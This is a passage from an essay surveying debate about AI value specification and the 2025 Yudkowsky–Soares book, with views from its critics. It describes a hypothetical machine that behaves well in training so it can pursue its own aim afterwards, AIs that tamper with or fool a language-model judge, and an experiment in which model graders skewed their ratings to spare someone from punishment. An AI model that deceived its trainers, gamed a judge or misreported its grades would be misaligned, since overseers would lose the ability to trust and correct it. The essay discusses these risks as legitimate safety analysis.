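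Another commenter in the 2023 thread argued that a better understanding of the world might not help at all, because as a network's model of the world improves, it takes less information to specify anything in it, including the wrong goals. Suppose that in a crude model it takes 30 bits to specify "what people value" and 20 to specify "what people rate highly". In a much better model the figures might be 12 and 2. The gap is 10 bits in both cases, so a learner that halves its preference for a goal with each extra bit would favour the wrong goal by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one, in either model.

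Trainers can overcome a bias like that with examples in which the two goals lead to different actions, but not if the wrong goal fits every example. The commenter worried mainly about a case of this kind, in which a machine with its own long-term aim behaves well during training so that it can pursue that aim afterwards.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked Barnett which goal he expected a machine to learn from a language-model judge. He offered three:

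| The machine wants | Would it tamper with the judge? | Would it use a text that fools the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that the judge rates as good | Yes | Yes |
| Outcomes that the judge would rate as good if it were working normally | No | Yes |
| Outcomes that are good for people | No | No |

Barnett meant the second. Kokotajlo imagined such a machine reading a paper that contains a harmful text that the judge scores very highly. The machine would produce that text even after training had ended and nobody was scoring it. He was sceptical that this middle goal would be safe enough, and wanted to see the case for it explained in detail.

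### How good must the judge be?

Some of the disagreement came from two meanings of "human values". One is what people tell you when you ask, which GPT-4 can reproduce quite well. The other is what people would conclude after much more knowledge and thought, which Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition. Soares had the second standard in mind. He said the hard part was always finding concepts that remain worth pursuing when something very powerful pursues them, rather than knowing to call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He doubted that ordinary humans could find such concepts directly either.

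Barnett objected that this raised the standard. The burning-building story requires only the judgments the wisher would make. Yudkowsky had also said that he did not mean perfection by alignment and would settle for an AI that almost certainly won't kill everyone. Barnett asked whether a moral and intelligent person who became godlike would destroy the world despite good intentions. One commenter answered "probably yes", because someone can be a good neighbour without being a good judge or general, and people have given little serious thought to how to be a good god-emperor.

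Bensinger didn't think this was the crux. He expected that making a superintelligence accept correction would take far less information than making it behave like a trustworthy person, which would take far less than making it pursue extrapolated volition. He would have been satisfied with a machine that built the technology for copying human brains into computers and then switched itself off. But he thought that even the smallest of these goals contains a lot of information, and that training for competence pushes against accepting correction.

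Even a small error in an AI's values can also have large consequences. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a future that keeps every human value except the dislike of boredom, and so repeats a single excellent experience forever. Barnett accepted that an AI with all our values except the one against murder could be catastrophic, and said his argument was only about how hard values are to specify. David Krueger, an AI researcher, added that the same small mismatch might be harmless in a chatbot but dangerous in a robot, which has many more ways to exploit it. The early systems that people tested for moral judgment mostly just produced text.

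### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, the first of its three sections explains the basic case for why AI is dangerous. In Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the central argument as the claim that even if you know how a mind was trained, you can predict little about what it will want outside the conditions of its training. The book adds ice cream, artificial sweeteners and the peacock's tail to the familiar example of contraception, and argues that nobody could have predicted any of them from natural selection. It concludes that nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful.

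In this form, the argument is entirely about motive, so GPT-4's moral fluency hardly affects it. It doesn't require a machine that misunderstands us or programmers who define happiness badly. The examples also suggest a weakness, because our ancestors never encountered ice cream while their tastes were evolving, whereas developers can put a model in unfamiliar situations and correct it before release. They can't do this for the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most, in which the model is strong enough that correction no longer works.

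Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book builds its conclusion into its premise by defining intelligence as the ability to both predict and steer the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without driving the car. This is a good point about systems that only predict, but it is less reassuring about the systems companies now sell, because developers have been giving language models tools, memory and long tasks so that they can steer.

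Some critics now accept that machines can learn our concepts, and place the danger in what selects the plan. In a discussion under *jdp reviews iabied*, one commenter says that AIs may share our concepts, but that many different "output heads", the last part of a network, which turns what it represents into what it does, could sit on top of them. The commenter adds that a close likeness to human minds wouldn't matter much if the AIs contained powerful planners that cared only about the chance of solving the problem.

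Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on open questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle, starting with how hard alignment is.

### What would change their minds

Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. To get a testable prediction, he asked Soares to name a kind of moral judgment that people could make but models still couldn't by 2028. One commenter disagreed outright, expecting progress to resemble that of self-driving cars, which were right most of the time long before they were reliable.

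Soares proposed a different test, in which a model trained only on text written up to 1990 is asked what superintelligent machines should do, to see whether it comes up with something like extrapolated volition. Most humans would fail this test. Passing it would be some evidence that the model could think deeply about the problem, although Soares said this bore only indirectly on what he cared about.

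Another commenter, Vojta Kovařík, thought that current models *do* care about our preferences, and that the question was how robustly. He would become more optimistic if developers could make a model that users can't trick into breaking its rules, without relying on separate filters. This seems a better test than the other two, because it measures how firmly a value controls behaviour when users push against it.

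The opposite challenge was to explain how anyone knows that a model only predicts our preferences and doesn't share them. The term "predictive loss" describes what researchers measure in training, which doesn't establish what the training produced. If no finding about today's models could be evidence of good motives, then their bad behaviour shouldn't be evidence of bad ones.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a version of this complaint against the book. The complaint doesn't apply to everyone on that side, since Kovařík and Soares both named results that would change their views. It has more force against the book's main prediction, which is about machines that nobody can test and then correct.

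Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that the book it reviews never shows that a capable AI must come to want things, but it also reports an Anthropic experiment that made the reviewer less sure of his view. Models had to grade transcripts. They gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished, and 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would.

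The models, acting as judges, changed their ratings according to what would happen next, apparently to spare someone. That is a kinder motive than the book predicts, but the result is also a problem for Barnett, because his plan needs a judge whose ratings developers can take at face value.
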